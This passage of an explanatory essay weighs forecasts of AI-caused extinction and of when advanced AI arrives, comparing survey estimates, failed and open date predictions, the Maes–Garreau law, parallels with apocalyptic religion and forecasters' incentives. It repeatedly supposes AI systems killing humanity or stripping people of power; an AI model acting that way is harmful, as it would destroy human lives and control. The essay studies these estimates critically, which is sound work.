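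Superforecasters are much less worried about extinction than most other groups. In a tournament that the Institute's researchers ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. But the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. They gave AI roughly a 2 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while the specialists gave it about 9 percent, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts that advanced AI will arrive late, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction, which also depends on the goals capable machines would have.

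### The numbers of 2026

Several researchers at AI companies gave much higher estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for DeepMind and OpenAI, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

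News reports often present such figures together although they refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites more than 270 experts who saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years unless governments and companies add safeguards. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a large enough financial crash would qualify even if nobody died.

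| Who estimated | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No deadline | 10% (median), 18.3% (average) |
| More than 270 experts | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | Five years | 10%, without more safeguards |
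| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No deadline given | About 50% |

Even among the rows about extinction, the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest. Forecasters who often give a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can check forecasts that way for an event that would happen only once. The percentages therefore reflect how worried informed people are rather than measure a known risk.

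### The record of predicted dates

Dates are easier to check than probabilities, because some of them have passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What would arrive | Date | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a human brain | 2010 | Met on his estimate of the brain's power |
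| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The singularity | By 2021 | Failed; he had dropped it |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots that reason as well as people | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then the merger | 2029 and 2045 | Open |

Moravec's first forecast shows why hardware trends can be a poor guide to machine intelligence. He estimated that a brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010. He had predicted the speed of computers correctly, but none of them could think like a person because nobody yet knew what programs to run on them.

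The failed predictions all gave dates that were too early, while the surveys have so far tended to give dates that are too late. Over eight years, the AI Impacts respondents moved their date for machines that can do every task nineteen years earlier. Because the errors run in both directions, there is no simple rule for correcting the next forecast. Good's failed prediction is evidence only about his timing, since the event may still happen later.

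The latest forecasts are for the near future. Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The dates moved closer in November. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the next year. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, who had written *AI 2027*, said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones adds that even among people who fear such disasters, most expect them to be years away.

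Much of the alarm came from a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Many forecasters had not expected so large an acceleration so soon. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts and superforecasters saw only an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, a measure combining hardware and software, would triple by 2029. However, test scores and effective compute are different measures, and a doubled pace does not prove runaway progress.

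### Whether forecasters predict what they wish for

Another reason to doubt a forecast is that its author may want it to be true. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds, and compared the dates they gave with their ages. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the predicted date always seemed to fall at about the time the predictor would turn seventy, just soon enough to save them from death. Kevin Kelly generalized this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive in the last years they could still be alive to enjoy it.

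The evidence for the law was a handful of anecdotes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a larger collection of 257. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's expected lifespan and found that the dates were spread widely before and after the forecaster's expected death, with no cluster near it. However, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the year, which is near enough to interest an audience but too distant for anyone to check soon.

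Individual cases also fit the law badly. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he would probably live to see the merger only if the medical advances he also predicts came true. Yudkowsky was in his teens when he chose 2021. The law also doesn't explain people who predict an early date for something they dread. Kokotajlo said his forecast left him "scared, sad, and angry". Fear can distort a forecast as much as hope can, but in a different way.

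### The comparison with religion

The British philosopher John Gray argues that modern faith in progress keeps the structure of the Christian story of salvation but replaces God with human knowledge. In his view, the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths, in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world. They thought a new one was coming soon, where the faithful would live in perfect, undying bodies. Geraci finds the same elements in Moravec and Kurzweil, who describe the body as weak and mortal and predict that machines will soon remake the world and people will live on in it as software. He also thinks such books help win prestige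 and funding for robotics and AI research.

The forecast's similarities to religious prophecy are real, but they don't show that it is false. A belief can resemble a myth, or comfort the person who holds it, and still be true. Many people described nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation, even though nuclear weapons were real. The history of religion can't settle whether machines will improve themselves, because that depends on chips, experiments and the returns to research. Unlike ancient prophecies, the forecast also comes with a growth equation that critics can test.

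The comparison with religion fits some forecasts much better than others. Kurzweil promises an end to death, and the young Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that resembles a benevolent god. Yudkowsky now forecasts the end of the world with no paradise to follow. Hanson's economy of copied minds offers no salvation, and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, with no single day on which the world ends.

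Gray and Geraci show that the idea could have spread even if the evidence for it were poor, because Western audiences already knew the story. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence for it. Their comparison is also a reason to watch what forecasters do after a predicted date passes. Religious groups have often responded to a failed prophecy by choosing a new date, and a forecaster who only ever moves the date has stopped learning from the evidence. Forecasters should still change their dates when the evidence changes, as the AI Impacts respondents did while AI was visibly improving.

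### What forecasters stand to gain

The heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to predict that superhuman machines are near. They need investors, customers and talented staff, who are easier to attract to a company that seems about to change the world. Wladawsky-Berger notes that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the Institute's panel expected it to take longer. Altman, Musk and the Collisons all had businesses to promote when they announced that the singularity had arrived.

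It is less clear whether a warning of extinction helps a company. The warning advertises how powerful the product is and may lead to rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but it also attracts investigators and frightens customers. Some people have given up their jobs to issue such warnings. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Organisations that campaign against the danger also depend on people believing in it, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect.

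Self-interest may have more influence on what companies say about their own choices. A company that wants to continue has good reason to stress that no company can stop alone. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate this difficulty and could stop unilaterally.

Companies also control much of the evidence. Anthropic blacked out the most important data in METR's November report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that competitors could have used the data to speed up their own research. That may well be true, but outsiders now cannot check the finding behind the year's most alarming forecasts. Mother Jones reports that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on Anthropic, since it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, though no law yet requires it to do so.
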